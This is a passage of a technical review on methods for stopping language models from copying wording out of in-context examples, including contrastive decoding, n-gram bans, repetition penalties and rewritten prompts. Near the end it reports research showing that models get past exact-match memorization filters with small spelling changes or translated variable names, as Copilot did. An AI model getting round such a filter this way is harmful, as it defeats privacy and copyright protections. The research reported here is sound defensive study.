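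Models with a dedicated copy output formed fewer induction heads in the rest of the network. Godey and Artzi gave models with 1.7 billion parameters the same 64 random tokens twice in a row and counted the heads with an induction score above 0.3. They found 4 in the new models and between 13 and 15 in ordinary ones. The new models still copied better, and their average scores on seven standard benchmarks were 0.4 to 0.9 points higher. This looks like another case of compensation during training, except that the designers chose where the copying would happen.

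These models copy more readily, so on their own they could make verbatim reuse worse. Godey and Artzi warn that they may reproduce sensitive or copyrighted material from their inputs more faithfully. The models' largest gains on a long-context benchmark, 16 to 29 points, came from a question-classification task where the model can copy its label from the examples. Without a test that excludes the target label from the examples, it isn't clear how much of that gain comes from better learning.

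But multiplying $g_t$ by a factor below 1 while the model runs could in principle reduce the influence of a separate copy output. Suppose the model has written "and a" in the kettle reply. The usual output gives "replacement" a probability of 10%, the copy output gives it 90%, and $g_t$ is 0.6, so the combined probability is 58%. Cutting $g_t$ to a quarter would lower this to 22%, and setting it to zero would lower it to 10%.

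Godey and Artzi's main experiments don't test this, and it may not work so neatly. The rest of the network still contains induction heads, so the usual output might favour "replacement" much more strongly than in this example. The two outputs were also trained together, so the usual one may be poor at predicting names and numbers that normally come from the copy output.

A more selective change would block copying from only some positions. Because the copy output scores each position separately, an operator could exclude the sample reply and keep the customer's message available, including the order number. Turning down attention heads or the whole copy output can't make that distinction. One of their experiments suggests that the copy output carries enough information for this to matter. After fine-tuning, the models answered questions about documents that only the copy output had access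 to, and with five distracting paragraphs they kept 90% to 97% of their usual accuracy. Testing the selective change requires the reverse experiment, in which the rest of the network has access to the sample reply and the copy output doesn't.

### Scale, cost and longer text

HAPAX has been tried only on models far smaller than those most people use. The main comparison used one training run per method at one billion parameters, and average accuracy on the abstractive tasks was only about 20%. The 2.8-billion-parameter versions showed the same pattern, with HAPAX ahead on 19 of 27 tasks in the standard test and on all 29 in the target-excluded test.

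Each one-billion-parameter model took about 576 hours of A100 processor time to train, and each larger one took about 1,344. HAPAX, as tested, requires training from scratch, which would take far more processor time for a large commercial model. Şahin and colleagues did not try fine-tuning a finished model with the same loss, which would require much less computation.

HAPAX also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, which is full of repetition. At step 5,000, the HAPAX model's loss on held-out text was 3.76 (a perplexity of about 43), compared with 2.67 (about 14) for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the random control. The gap comes from repeated text, since the HAPAX model predicted slightly better than the ordinary model at positions where copying could not help.

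The tests of learning from examples used only short answers, so they don't show how the training affects the copying of sentences from a sample reply. The training rule might reduce this copying. For example, after the model has written "and a", the rule discourages "replacement" because that word followed "a" in the sample. But the rule would also discourage the model from finishing an order number it has started to copy from the customer's message.

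## Decoding experiments that contrast two prompts or two models

HAPAX discourages copying from both the sample reply and the customer's message. Contrastive decoding could in principle treat the two sources differently, without changing the model's weights. Before choosing each token, it computes one set of scores from the full prompt and another from a contrast run, which should share the unwanted tendency but lack the information that points to the right answer. The choice then depends partly on the difference between the two sets of scores.

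Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, give a general formula for this. With $z$ for a token's logit under the full prompt and $z'$ for its logit in the contrast run, it is

$$\text{adjusted score}=z+a\,(z-z')$$

The number $a$ sets the strength, and $a=0$ gives ordinary decoding. The formula multiplies each token's probability $p$ under the full prompt by $(p/p')^a$, where $p'$ is its probability in the contrast run, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. At $a=0.5$, a token four times as likely under the full prompt as in the contrast run has its probability doubled before rescaling.

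### A worked example

Take the vowel puzzle again, with Dolphin 2, Beautiful 5 and then Octopus. Suppose the contrast run keeps both examples but replaces "Octopus" with an unrelated query. With invented scores and $a=0.5$, the calculation goes like this:

| Token | Full prompt | Contrast run | Adjusted score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (copied) | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 58% | 39% |
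| 3 (correct) | 2.6 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 39% | 59% |
| 7 (neither) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3% | 2% |

The score for 2, the copied answer, hardly depends on the query, which suggests that it comes from the examples. The score for 3, the correct answer, drops by 1.8 without "Octopus", so the formula raises it by half that amount. The formula raises the score for 2 only slightly, so 3 overtakes it. With these numbers, 3 scores higher at any strength above 0.25.

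This contrast run still lets the model reuse an answer from the examples when that answer is right. If the query were "Rocket", which has two vowels, the score for 2 would be higher with the real query than in the contrast run. HAPAX lacks this flexibility, which is one reason it did badly at classification.

An ordinary word can be a poor replacement query because it has its own vowel count. If that word also had three vowels, the contrast run would favour 3, and the subtraction would penalise the right answer. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, avoided much of this problem by using a query with no content, such as "N/A". They recorded how strongly the model favoured each possible answer on that query, then adjusted the scores so that it favoured none. The biases they wanted to remove included a preference for answers near the end of the prompt, which can easily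 produce copying errors. Average accuracy for GPT-3 and GPT-2 rose by up to 30 percentage points. Their method needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it suits classification better than free-form writing.

### The plausibility cutoff

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Contrastive Decoding*, using a large model and a small one. They ranked tokens only by the difference in log-probability between the two models, which is the ranking the general formula approaches as $a$ becomes very large. This can promote nonsense, such as the token "NetMessage" in one of their examples. The large model gave it a probability of 3 in a billion and the small model 8 in 100 trillion, so its difference in log-probability was much larger than that of the correct continuation, "1961".

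They therefore allow only tokens that the large model already finds reasonably likely:

$$\mathcal V=\{v:\ p(v)\ \ge\ c\cdot\max_w p(w)\}$$

With $c=0.1$, their usual setting, the cutoff keeps only tokens that are at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one. In the vowel example, the threshold is 5.8%, which removes the token "7" and keeps the other two.

The cutoff also corrects the opposite mistake, where the contrast gives the right token too low a score. After "unic", both models give the rest of "unicorn" a probability of about 99%, so the difference is close to zero and a bad continuation could easily score higher. But no other token reaches a tenth of the top probability, so the cutoff leaves only the right one.

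At this setting, any token with more than 91% of the probability is the only candidate left, so the contrast run can't affect the choice. That should protect an order number that the model is copying confidently, but it also protects text copied confidently from a sample reply.

### Contrasting with no context

The best-known contrast run leaves out the context. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) calls this context-aware decoding and uses it to make models rely *more* on the documents in their prompts. For example, a model given a document saying that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022 might still answer "two" when asked how many times it has won, because the model learned that number in training. The run without the document also favours "two", so the formula promotes answers that the document supports. On a test in which the document contradicts what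 the model has learned, LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 37.7% with $a=1$.

If the context is a set of examples, this subtraction strengthens everything the examples contribute. Without the examples, a model that saw "Octopus" would have no particular reason to answer 2, so the formula could favour the copied answer as well as the correct one. *Language Models Can See Better* (2025) proposes using this contrast with examples to make them more influential.

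Making $a$ negative weakens the context's influence. Flemings, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models*, tested $a=-0.5$, which averages the scores from the runs with and without a document. They had Llama 3 8B summarise 1,000 news articles in up to 50 tokens each. With ordinary decoding, 285 summaries took at least half their tokens directly from the article, compared with 8 at $a=-0.5$ and 429 at $a=0.5$.

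This is a very large reduction in verbatim copying from a prompt, but the summaries also became much worse. Their overlap with human summaries fell from 17.4 to 10.3 out of 100, and a measure of faithfulness to the article fell from 85.6 to 69.2. Half of each score came from a run without the article. The loss was smaller when the model answered medical questions, where it could rely on its own knowledge. Heavily copied answers fell from 58 to 0, and overlap with the reference answers fell from 19.2 to 17.7.

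Reversing the sign for examples would probably do similar harm. A model that sees only "Octopus" might start describing the animal, and the average would give that guess as much weight as the attempt to count vowels. The harm should be smaller when the prompt also explains the task in words, since the contrast run would keep the explanation. It would be severe for codes such as "K1" and "K2" that only the examples define.

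Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, use a different reversal to stop models from reciting books and news stories they have memorised. They include the protected text only in the contrast run, so the formula penalises tokens that the text makes more likely. They found this effective against recitation, but slow and with some risk to the model's usefulness. They class it as suitable only for memorised text. It is a poor fit for prompt examples, because these have to be in the ordinary run to teach the model anything.

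Comparing the two runs also gives a better way to measure copying. Flemings and colleagues define the influence of a piece of context as the change in an output's log-probability when they remove that piece. On the medical questions, GPT-Neo 1.3B gave slightly more answers that were heavily copied than OPT 1.3B did (54 against 47), but the documents influenced it less. GPT-Neo had trained on abstracts from the same source, so it had probably already learned some of the wording. In the kettle reply, "We are sorry" should get a low influence score because the model would probably write it without the sample, while the promise of a replacement should get a higher score.

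### Keeping the labels and changing the inputs

*Enhancing Input-Label Mapping in In-Context Learning with Contrastive Decoding* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes in-context contrastive decoding, which builds the contrast run from mismatched examples. The method keeps each example's label but replaces the input with one that belongs to a different label. For instance, a glowing review marked "positive" becomes a hostile review marked "positive". The number and order of the labels don't change, so any preference that comes from a label's frequency or position should be similar in both runs. The runs differ mainly in whether the labels fit the inputs.

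They tested six models with up to eight billion parameters on seven classification tasks, with 16 examples per prompt and $a=1$. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 to 3.1 points in every model, including from 77.6% to 79.4% in Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the improvement came from Subj, the test of subjective sentences, where accuracy rose by an average of 8.2 points across the six models, compared with about 1.1 on the other six tasks. The gains were smaller when the researchers chose examples that resembled the query instead of picking them at random.

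Their comparison of contrast runs shows how much the choice matters. These are average accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B with randomly chosen examples:

| Contrast run | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary decoding) | 77.6% |
| No examples | 73.0% |
| Examples with changed labels | 77.3% |
| Examples with changed inputs | 79.4% |

Removing the examples from the contrast run, as context-aware decoding would, lowered accuracy by 4.6 points. One likely reason is that this amplified the model's preference for certain labels along with the useful information. Peng and colleagues changed the inputs rather than the labels because changing the labels introduces a new preference into the contrast run.

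The researchers did not measure copying, and counting copying errors would be of little use here because 16 random examples usually include every label. The results make it plausible that this contrast run reduces blind reuse of labels, but they did not test text generation.

### Contrasting with a random source text

A contrast run can also replace the text the model has to work on. Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023) did this for translation, without examples in the prompt, in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*. Translation models sometimes produce text unrelated to the source, and such text should be about as likely with a random source sentence as with the real one. The paper's source-contrastive decoding therefore looks for a translation that is likely given the real source and unlikely given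 a random one. It varies the general formula by subtracting probabilities instead of logits.

Across 57 language pairs, this method cut one kind of looping output in a small translation model, M2M-100, from 9.3% of translations to 2.0%. However, the number of translations mistakenly written in English rose from 260 to 375, out of 57,684. Both runs specified the same target language, so the subtraction may have weakened the signal to use it.

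Contrasting the real input with a random sentence reduced output in the source language, which is often a copy of the input, only from 55 cases to 47. In a second model, SMaLL-100, such output rose from 63 cases to 70. A random sentence doesn't make a model more likely to copy the real one, so the contrast doesn't cancel the tendency to copy.

Sennrich and colleagues then added contrast runs with the real source text but the wrong target language, either English or the source language. Output in the source language fell to 28 cases in M2M-100 and 21 in SMaLL-100, and mistaken English output in M2M-100 fell to 88 cases. This suggests that a contrast run meant to reduce copying from examples should contain the same examples as the full prompt, since a run with random examples would have little effect on copying from the real ones.

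### A weaker model as the contrast run

Li and colleagues gave a large and a small model the same kind of text and relied on their difference in ability. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do, so the text a small model rates as likely is a rough guide to what a large one should avoid. This approach may help reduce copying from examples, since even small networks form induction heads but are much worse at abstractive tasks. If the small model is an n-gram model fitted to the text so far, the method becomes a soft version of n-gram blocking, which penalises repeated sequences directly.

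The most direct evidence that contrastive decoding reduces copying from a prompt comes from O'Brien and Lewis's *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023). They paired LLaMA-65B with a similar 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Each prompt had eight worked examples with written reasoning. They generated 26,000 answers with contrastive decoding, using $a=0.5$ and the 0.1 cutoff, and another 26,000 with ordinary sampling, and counted how many tokens the answers shared with the prompt.

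The contrastive answers overlapped less with the prompts, though O'Brien and Lewis show the size of the reduction only in a graph. Shorter answers can't explain the reduction, because the contrastive answers averaged 217 characters, compared with 215 for ordinary sampling. The models also followed the examples' format about equally often, and a program could read the final answer in 95.6% of cases, compared with 95.2% for ordinary sampling. Accuracy on these sampled answers rose from 44.6% to 51.1%.

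However, the paper's main text describes copying from the prompt, while the graph's caption describes copying from the question, which is the new problem. An answer has to repeat some of the question's names and numbers. The result therefore shows that the model reused less wording from somewhere in its prompt, but not that it copied less from the eight examples. Also, only the contrastive runs used the cutoff. O'Brien and Lewis tested how the cutoff alone affected accuracy, but they don't report its effect on overlap.

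They suggest that less copying may be related to better reasoning, since repeating the question adds nothing new. A manual check of 100 problems gives little evidence for or against this. Ordinary decoding made 54 errors and contrastive decoding made 52. Contrastive decoding had slightly fewer missing steps and misunderstandings but twice as many arithmetic errors (8 against 4).

Factual recall got worse, with accuracy falling from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA (science questions) and from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions). This may be partly because the contrast adds little to the score of a correct answer when the small model also gives it a high probability, but can add a lot to a wrong answer that only the large model treats as plausible.

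O'Brien and Lewis also tried using the large model, LLaMA-65B, for the contrast run, giving it worked examples that contained wrong reasoning. This raised accuracy only from 51.0% to 52.0%, compared with 56.8% when the small model supplied the contrast. LLaMA-65B still scored 41.3% with the wrong examples, so the two runs may have been too alike for the difference to help.

These experiments used models without instruction tuning, and no test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how much a model copies from its examples under contrastive decoding. Such a test would be fairly simple with an open model, because researchers could keep the prompts fixed, change only $a$, and count copying errors or shared word sequences.

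### Strength and cost

The best strength depends on both runs. O'Brien and Lewis paired their small model with four sizes of LLaMA on GSM8K, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Strength | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-30B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=0$ | 10.7 | 17.0 | 35.2 | 51.0 |
| $a=0.25$ | 11.5 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 57.7 |
| $a=0.5$ | 13.6 | 22.9 | 43.4 | 56.8 |
| $a=1$ | 11.0 | 20.4 | 42.0 | 44.6 |

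For the largest model, doubling the contrast strength from 0.5 to 1 turned a gain of about 6 points into a loss of about 6. Strong contrast is riskier when the gap in ability between the two models is larger. A second model that is too capable can also lower accuracy. Using a fully trained 7B model in that role lowered LLaMA-65B's accuracy to 49.9%, while using a version from early in its training raised it to 57.0%.

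In-context contrastive decoding was much less sensitive to the strength $a$. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 65.3% at $a=0$, 67.0% at $a=1$ and 67.3% at $a=2$. Both runs use the same model and labels, so their scores probably differ less. The best strength for reducing copying could be different from the best strength for accuracy.

A contrast run on the same model requires a second forward pass for every token, which roughly doubles the computation if the two prompts are about the same length. Using a small model for the contrast adds much less. O'Brien and Lewis estimate that theirs added 3.25% in total, including the computation for slightly longer answers. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) describes saving computation by applying the contrast only where the model is uncertain about the next token. That might miss much of the copying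 in longer text, because a model may be quite confident while it copies.

People who rent access to a closed model may be unable to use the method because it needs the scores for all plausible tokens in both runs. Flemings and colleagues used only open models because providers of closed models restrict access to these scores.

### Effects on format and longer replies

If the contrast run keeps the examples, subtracting its scores also penalizes the format and vocabulary that the examples demonstrate. Suppose the shop's examples label complaints "K1" and "K2", and the new complaint concerns a double charge. Under the full prompt, "K1" scores 3.0 and the word "billing" scores 2.2. When "N/A" replaces the complaint, "K1" still scores 2.7, because the examples promote it whatever the complaint, but "billing" drops to −0.5. At $a=0.5$, "K1" gets 3.15 and "billing" gets 3.55. The model then writes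 a sensible word that the shop's software can't read. The plausibility cutoff doesn't prevent this, because "billing" was already a likely token under the full prompt.

The experiments give mixed evidence on how common loss of format would be. O'Brien and Lewis saw none, but they used a weaker model for the contrast. The rise in mistaken English output in translation looks like a failure of this kind. In classification, restricting the choice to the permitted labels would avoid the problem.

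Contrasting two prompts should preserve the customer's order number better than most of the other fixes, though no one seems to have tested this. If the contrast prompt contains the sample reply and an unrelated complaint, the order number appears only in the full prompt. The model will usually score its digits much higher with the full prompt than with the contrast prompt, so the formula favours copying them.

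The kettle reply is harder because once the model has written "We are sorry about the double charge, and a", both runs include those words. They imply that the customer paid twice, so the contrast run may also give "refund" a fairly high score, even without her complaint. That would shrink the difference that should favour "refund" over "replacement". Flemings and colleagues found something similar with OPT-1.3B, where the document influenced the first ten tokens of an answer more than later ones.

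Sennrich and colleagues cite earlier research on translation, which found that a model is very likely to continue copying once it has started. After "a replacement will leave", the next word of the sample may well have more than 91% of the probability, in which case the cutoff removes every alternative. The contrast would therefore have to change the first word or two of the copied clause, while "refund" still has a reasonable chance.

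## Decoding rules that block or penalise repeated sequences

Contrastive decoding estimates which words come from an example by comparing two sets of scores. Many programs that run language models include simpler rules, which check each possible next token against the text so far and forbid or penalise those that would repeat it. These rules don't need a second run of the model and add very little computation. But developers designed most of them to stop a model from repeating itself, and most tests measure how well they do that.

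### How n-gram blocking works

An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ consecutive tokens, and n-gram blocking forbids any token that would complete an n-gram already in the text. Before each new token, the program does the following:

1. It takes the last $n-1$ tokens of the text so far.
2. It finds every earlier place where the same tokens occur in the same order.
3. It notes which token came next in each of those places.
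4. It sets the logits of those tokens to minus infinity, so their probability is zero.

In a text of the form A B … A, a ban on repeated $n$-grams with $n=2$ finds the earlier A and forbids B. An induction head does much the same lookup but promotes B. The ban changes only the final scores, so the network still computes whatever made B likely, and that may also make close substitutes for B likely.

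The choice of $n$ matters a great deal in the kettle reply, which shares two runs of words with the sample: "We are sorry" and the eight-word clause "and a replacement will leave our warehouse tomorrow". If each word is one token and commas don't count, a ban with $n=9$ does nothing. With $n=8$, it forbids only "tomorrow", so the model might write "today" instead. With $n=4$, it forbids "will" after "and a replacement", but by then the model has already written the wrong remedy and can finish with "is on its way". The ban forbids "replacement" after "and a" only when $n$ is 3 or less, and the model could then write "refund". It then also forbids "sorry" after "We are", so the model has to word the apology differently.

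### Which text the program searches

If the program searches only the model's own output, it won't change the kettle reply, because no word occurs in it twice. Searching the whole prompt catches the borrowed clause, but it also covers the customer's message. If her order number is four tokens long, a ban with $n=3$ forbids the third token at the latest, and the model gets the number wrong. For this problem, it is best to search only the sample replies, so that the model can still copy the order number.

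Standard software doesn't make it easy to choose which text an n-gram ban covers. In the widely used Transformers library, the ordinary ban covers both the prompt and the output for most language models, according to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*. A separate option searches only the prompt. In the documentation's example of this option, Alice says that she loves cats and asks Bob what he loves. Without the ban, a small model has Bob repeat her words. When the option bans pairs of tokens that appear in the prompt, Bob answers, "My cats are very cute."

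The component behind this option takes the text to search as an input, so a developer could probably give it the sample replies alone. Another program, vLLM, accepts a list of forbidden phrases, which could include phrases from the samples. According to vLLM's *sampling params*, the program forbids only the last token of each phrase, so a long phrase has the same weakness as a large $n$.

### When the ban removes the format or the answer

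A ban over the whole prompt can also make the correct output impossible. Suppose a prompt contains the examples "City: Paris. Country: France." and "City: Tokyo. Country: Japan.", followed by "City: Lyon." The model should write "Country: France." If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the ban interferes at a different point for each $n$:

| $n$ | First required token that the ban forbids | Earlier text that triggers it |
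|---|---|---|
| 2 | "Country" | the full stop before it |
| 3 | the colon | ". Country" |
| 4 | "France" | ". Country:" |
| 5 | the final full stop | ". Country: France" |
| 6 | none | none |

At $n=2$, the model can't start the label "Country:", and even if it found another way to write "Country", the ban would block the colon. At $n=4$, the model can write the label but not the right answer, because an example already used it. In classification, this would block nearly every correct answer, since nearly all of them already appear in the examples.

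At $n=6$, the model can produce the whole correct output, but it can also make a copying error, such as answering "Country: France." to the query "City: Cairo." A ban with $n=4$ would prevent that error, but it would also forbid "France" for Lyon. No value of $n$ blocks "France" for Cairo while allowing it for Lyon, because the ban doesn't depend on which city the query names.

Exempting the template text has a similar drawback. If "Country", the colon and the full stop are always allowed, the model can still write the label, even at $n=2$. But it can't write "France" after the colon, because "France" has followed a colon before. The program could instead stop matching whenever it reaches an exempt token, but then the model could write "France" after the colon whether or not it was correct.

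Hugging Face similarly warns that in ordinary writing, a ban on repeated pairs might allow an article about New York to name the city only once. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, advises most users to turn the ban off or set $n$ high. That is sensible for preserving format, but a ban with a high $n$ would not block the kettle clause.

### Repetition, presence and frequency penalties

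Penalties lower a token's score without ruling it out. The repetition penalty applies to every token that has already appeared, whatever came before it. In the source code of MindNLP, an open-source language library, the new logit is

$$z'=\begin{cases}z/\theta & \text{if } z\ge 0\\ z\,\theta & \text{if } z<0\end{cases}$$

where $\theta$ is the strength of the penalty and 1 means no penalty. Hugging Face cites a recommendation of about 1.2 from the original paper. At that setting, a logit of 6 falls to 5, while a logit of 0.6 falls only to 0.5. This is a slightly odd rule, because adding the same number to every logit would leave the model's probabilities unchanged but would change the size of the penalty.

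The presence and frequency penalties subtract a fixed amount instead. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* gives the formula for both:

$$z'=z-c\,\alpha_{\text{freq}}-\mathbf 1[c>0]\,\alpha_{\text{pres}}$$

Here $c$ is the number of times the model has sampled the token, and $\mathbf 1[c>0]$ is 1 if $c$ is above 0 and 0 otherwise. With both coefficients at 0.5, a token that has been sampled three times loses 2 points. OpenAI suggests values of 0.1 to 1 for mild repetition and warns that values up to 2 can noticeably degrade the text.

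Since $c$ counts only sampled tokens, these two penalties ignore the prompt. vLLM also applies them only to generated text, and Google Cloud's *content generation parameters* describes the same behaviour. The penalties therefore can't stop a model from copying a word from an example for the first time. They would have no effect on the kettle reply, even at the highest setting.

The repetition penalty counts prompt tokens in both Transformers and vLLM, although Transformers lets a developer exempt the prompt. The penalty would make "replacement" less likely in the kettle reply. But if the customer had asked for a refund, it would also penalise "refund", along with the digits of her order number. Transformers also has an encoder repetition penalty, but values above 1 make prompt tokens more likely, so raising it to reduce copying would increase copying.

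### DRY, a penalty that grows with the match

The DRY sampler, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", combines the lookup of n-gram blocking with a gradual penalty. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann proposed it in 2024, and several popular programs for running open models have adopted it. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, define it as

$$z'(v)=\begin{cases}z(v)-\lambda\,\beta^{\,m-L} & \text{if } m\ge L \text{ and } v\notin B\\ z(v) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

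For a candidate token $v$, $m$ is the length of the longest sequence at the end of the text that also occurs earlier with $v$ directly after it. $L$ is the match length at which the penalty starts, $\lambda$ sets the penalty's initial size, and $\beta$ sets how fast it grows. $B$ is a set of sequence breakers, tokens that DRY never penalises and that end a match. In one passage of the paper, the penalty starts only when the match exceeds $L$, but in the formal definition it starts at $L$.

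*DRY*, the code that added the rule to the popular interface text-generation-webui, sets $\beta=1.75$ and $L=2$ by default, with the newline, colon, quotation mark and asterisk as breakers. It sets $\lambda=0$, so the rule is off until the user turns it on. *llama : add DRY sampler*, which added the rule to llama.cpp, uses the same defaults for $\lambda$ and $\beta$ and searches the whole context, including any examples in the prompt. Weidmann and colleagues used $\lambda=0.8$ in their main tests and searched the last 1,024 tokens.

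With $\lambda=0.8$ and the default $\beta$ and $L$, the penalty on "our" in the kettle reply is $0.8\times1.75^{5-2}=4.29$, because the five words before it match the sample. The table shows the penalty for each copied word, again ignoring commas. The last column shows the word's probability after the penalty if it would otherwise have been 95%.

| Next word | Match length | Penalty | New probability |
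|---|---|---|---|
| replacement | 2 | 0.80 | 90% |
| will | 3 | 1.40 | 82% |
| leave | 4 | 2.45 | 62% |
| our | 5 | 4.29 | 21% |
| warehouse | 6 | 7.50 | 1% |
| tomorrow | 7 | 13.13 | below 0.01% |

DRY would probably stop the copying around "leave" or "our", after the model has already generated the promise of a replacement. The mistake falls within the kind of short repeat that DRY's gradual penalty is meant to tolerate.

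A long order number would have the opposite problem. If the model copied an eight-token number from the customer's message, DRY would apply the same 13.13-point penalty to the last token, reducing the correct token's probability from 99.99% to about 2%. SillyTavern's *Common Settings*, the documentation for a chat program that supports DRY, recommends adding names to the breakers if they need to repeat. That works for a fixed list of names, but each customer has a different order number.

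With the default breakers, DRY would penalise nothing in the city example. At "Country", the match is only one token long, which is too short to count. The colon after it follows a two-token match, but it is a breaker, so DRY never penalises it. The colon also ends the match, so DRY doesn't penalise the country's name either, even if the name is a wrong answer copied from an example.

### Tests of repetition and its costs

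Weidmann and colleagues compared these rules on several open models, using prompts for dialogue, creative writing, formatted text and other tasks. They mainly measured the share of steps at which the new token extends a match of at least four tokens with earlier text. On average across three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, DRY reduced this share from 12.4% to 6.5%. The repetition penalty reduced it to 8.3%, the frequency penalty to 9.7% and the presence penalty to 11.2%. Contrastive decoding with a smaller model raised it to 14.5%.

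A control intervened as often as DRY but on randomly chosen tokens. It left the share at 12.1%, so DRY's effect comes from finding repeated sequences, not from changing the scores in general.

For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, they also measured the effect on performance. MT-Bench scores replies to open-ended questions out of 10, and the MMLU prompts contained five in-context examples:

| Rule | Steps extending a match | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
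|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 8.95 | 79.2% | 92.1% |
| Repetition penalty | 6.5% | 8.61 | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| N-gram ban | 3.5% | 8.12 | 71.4% | 81.2% |
| DRY | 4.2% | 8.97 | 79.1% | 92.0% |

The ban reduced repetition the most, but it lowered scores by 7.8 points on MMLU and 10.9 on GSM8K. DRY barely lowered either score. A plausible reason for the ban's effect on MMLU is that, as in the city example, the model may have to repeat a format that all five examples use. On GSM8K, a solution often needs to repeat phrases and quantities from the problem.

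Weidmann and colleagues list the ban's setting as $n=4$ in their main evaluation. A token that extends a four-token match necessarily completes a repeated four-token sequence, so the ban should have reduced the share of such tokens to zero, but it didn't in any of the models. Perhaps the ban and the measure covered different text, or some runs used a larger $n$. Either would make it hard to know exactly which ban caused the losses in accuracy.

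DRY does little harm to formatted text, largely because of its breakers. In a test with tables and scripted dialogue, Qwen2.5-7B needed to repeat many punctuation marks. DRY penalised a token that the format required at 1.2% of steps with the standard breakers and at 28.4% without them. Removing the breakers also made the output much less like the unmodified model's. People who compared DRY with the repetition penalty preferred DRY's formatting in 64% of cases and the penalty's in 8%. Some complained that the repetition penalty had broken bulleted lists.

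The results are less reassuring about whether DRY preserves useful copying. Weidmann and colleagues included prompts that ask for an exact copy, and they count DRY's reduction in repeated sequences on these prompts as a benefit. But an accurate copy consists of repeated sequences, so a model that miscopied the text would also score better. One would have to check the copies against the originals to see whether DRY caused such errors.

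None of these results measures how much a model copies from in-context examples. The prompts mostly tested for looping, and the MMLU scores show only that DRY didn't interfere with answering questions when examples were present. Weidmann invented DRY and helped evaluate it, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Near-copies that pass an exact-match rule

The best evidence on how models get around such rules concerns text copied from training data, not from the prompt. A model recites training data from its weights, so the passage may not appear in the prompt, and a rule that searches the prompt would then miss it. A list of training text would likewise miss a clause copied from a reply that the shop wrote last week.

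In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) listed ten-token sequences that occurred at least ten times in the Pile. They stored the list in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a listed sequence but occasionally flags an unlisted one. Whenever a token would have completed a listed sequence, they made the model choose a different token.

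They then gave GPT-Neo models the first 50 tokens of passages from the training data and compared the next 50 with the originals. Blocking made the continuations much less similar to the originals, but many were still close copies. Across models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, the average BLEU score stayed around 0.6, on a scale where 1 is an exact match. The models misspelled a word, changed the spacing or punctuation, or wrote "&" for "and", then continued the passage. In 0.16% of cases, blocking made the continuation noticeably more similar to the original.

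Ippolito and colleagues found the same weakness in a filter that GitHub's coding assistant Copilot used to block long matches with public code. The filter stopped Copilot from completing a famous function from the game *Quake*, but when the researchers translated the variable names in the prompt into French, Copilot wrote the rest of the function with French names.

An exact-match rule can still allow a lot of copying. A ban with $n=10$ allows nine copied tokens, one changed token, then nine more copied ones. Up to 90% of the tokens could come from the source, and 70% of the three-token sequences could still match. With $n=4$, up to 75% of the tokens could be copied, but only in runs of at most three. Lowering $n$ further reduces copying, but it also forbids more stock phrases and more of the required format.

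Banning exact copies of sample replies could easily lead to near-copies too, perhaps more easily than with training passages, because the sample stays in the prompt and the model can return to it after each change. Feucht and colleagues' paraphrases suggest that a model can carry over the meaning of a passage without its exact tokens. Nobody seems to have measured how often a ban on sample replies leads to near-copies, but a test could use Ippolito and colleagues' design with sample replies in place of training passages.

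Unlike the other fixes, n-gram blocking guarantees that the output will contain no sequence of $n$ or more tokens that also appears in the text the program searched. This is useful if a shop must never send one customer a long passage from another customer's reply. However, the output can still repeat the same meaning in other words, or even the same words if different spacing or capitalisation turns them into different tokens.

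Blocking also doesn't help a model understand the task. In the vowel puzzle, where the examples are "Dolphin 2" and "Beautiful 5" and the model must answer for "Octopus", a program could eliminate copying errors by forbidding 2 and 5. A model that can't count vowels would then answer 4 or 1, and its accuracy might not improve.

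## Comparisons of rewritten examples, and reports from use

An n-gram ban restricts what a model can write during generation. A prompt writer can act earlier by removing details the model might copy from the examples. This doesn't require access to the network or its scores, so it also works with closed models. However, the wording a model might copy is often what teaches it the task.

### One reply, rewritten four ways

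The shop's sample reply was "We are sorry your kettle arrived cracked, and a replacement will leave our warehouse tomorrow", and the new complaint is about a double charge. The shop could rewrite its example in any of these ways:

| Version | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Placeholders | The complaint becomes "[PROBLEM]" and the reply becomes "We are sorry about [PROBLEM], and [REMEDY]." |
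| Description | "Each reply is one sentence. It apologises for the customer's problem, then says what the shop will do and when." |
| Varied examples | The kettle reply, plus "Thank you for telling us about the late parcel, which should reach you on Friday" and "Your lamp was the wrong colour, so we refunded you today" |
| Instruction only | "Apologise in one sentence and offer a remedy. Replace damaged goods and refund payments taken in error." |

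The placeholder version keeps "We are sorry" but removes the clause that caused the trouble, so "and" is followed by a blank instead of "a replacement". The template still shows the shape of a reply, and using the same placeholder in the complaint and the reply shows that the problem comes from the complaint. But the template no longer shows that this shop replaces cracked goods, or how specific a remedy should be, so "We will look into it" would fit the blank.

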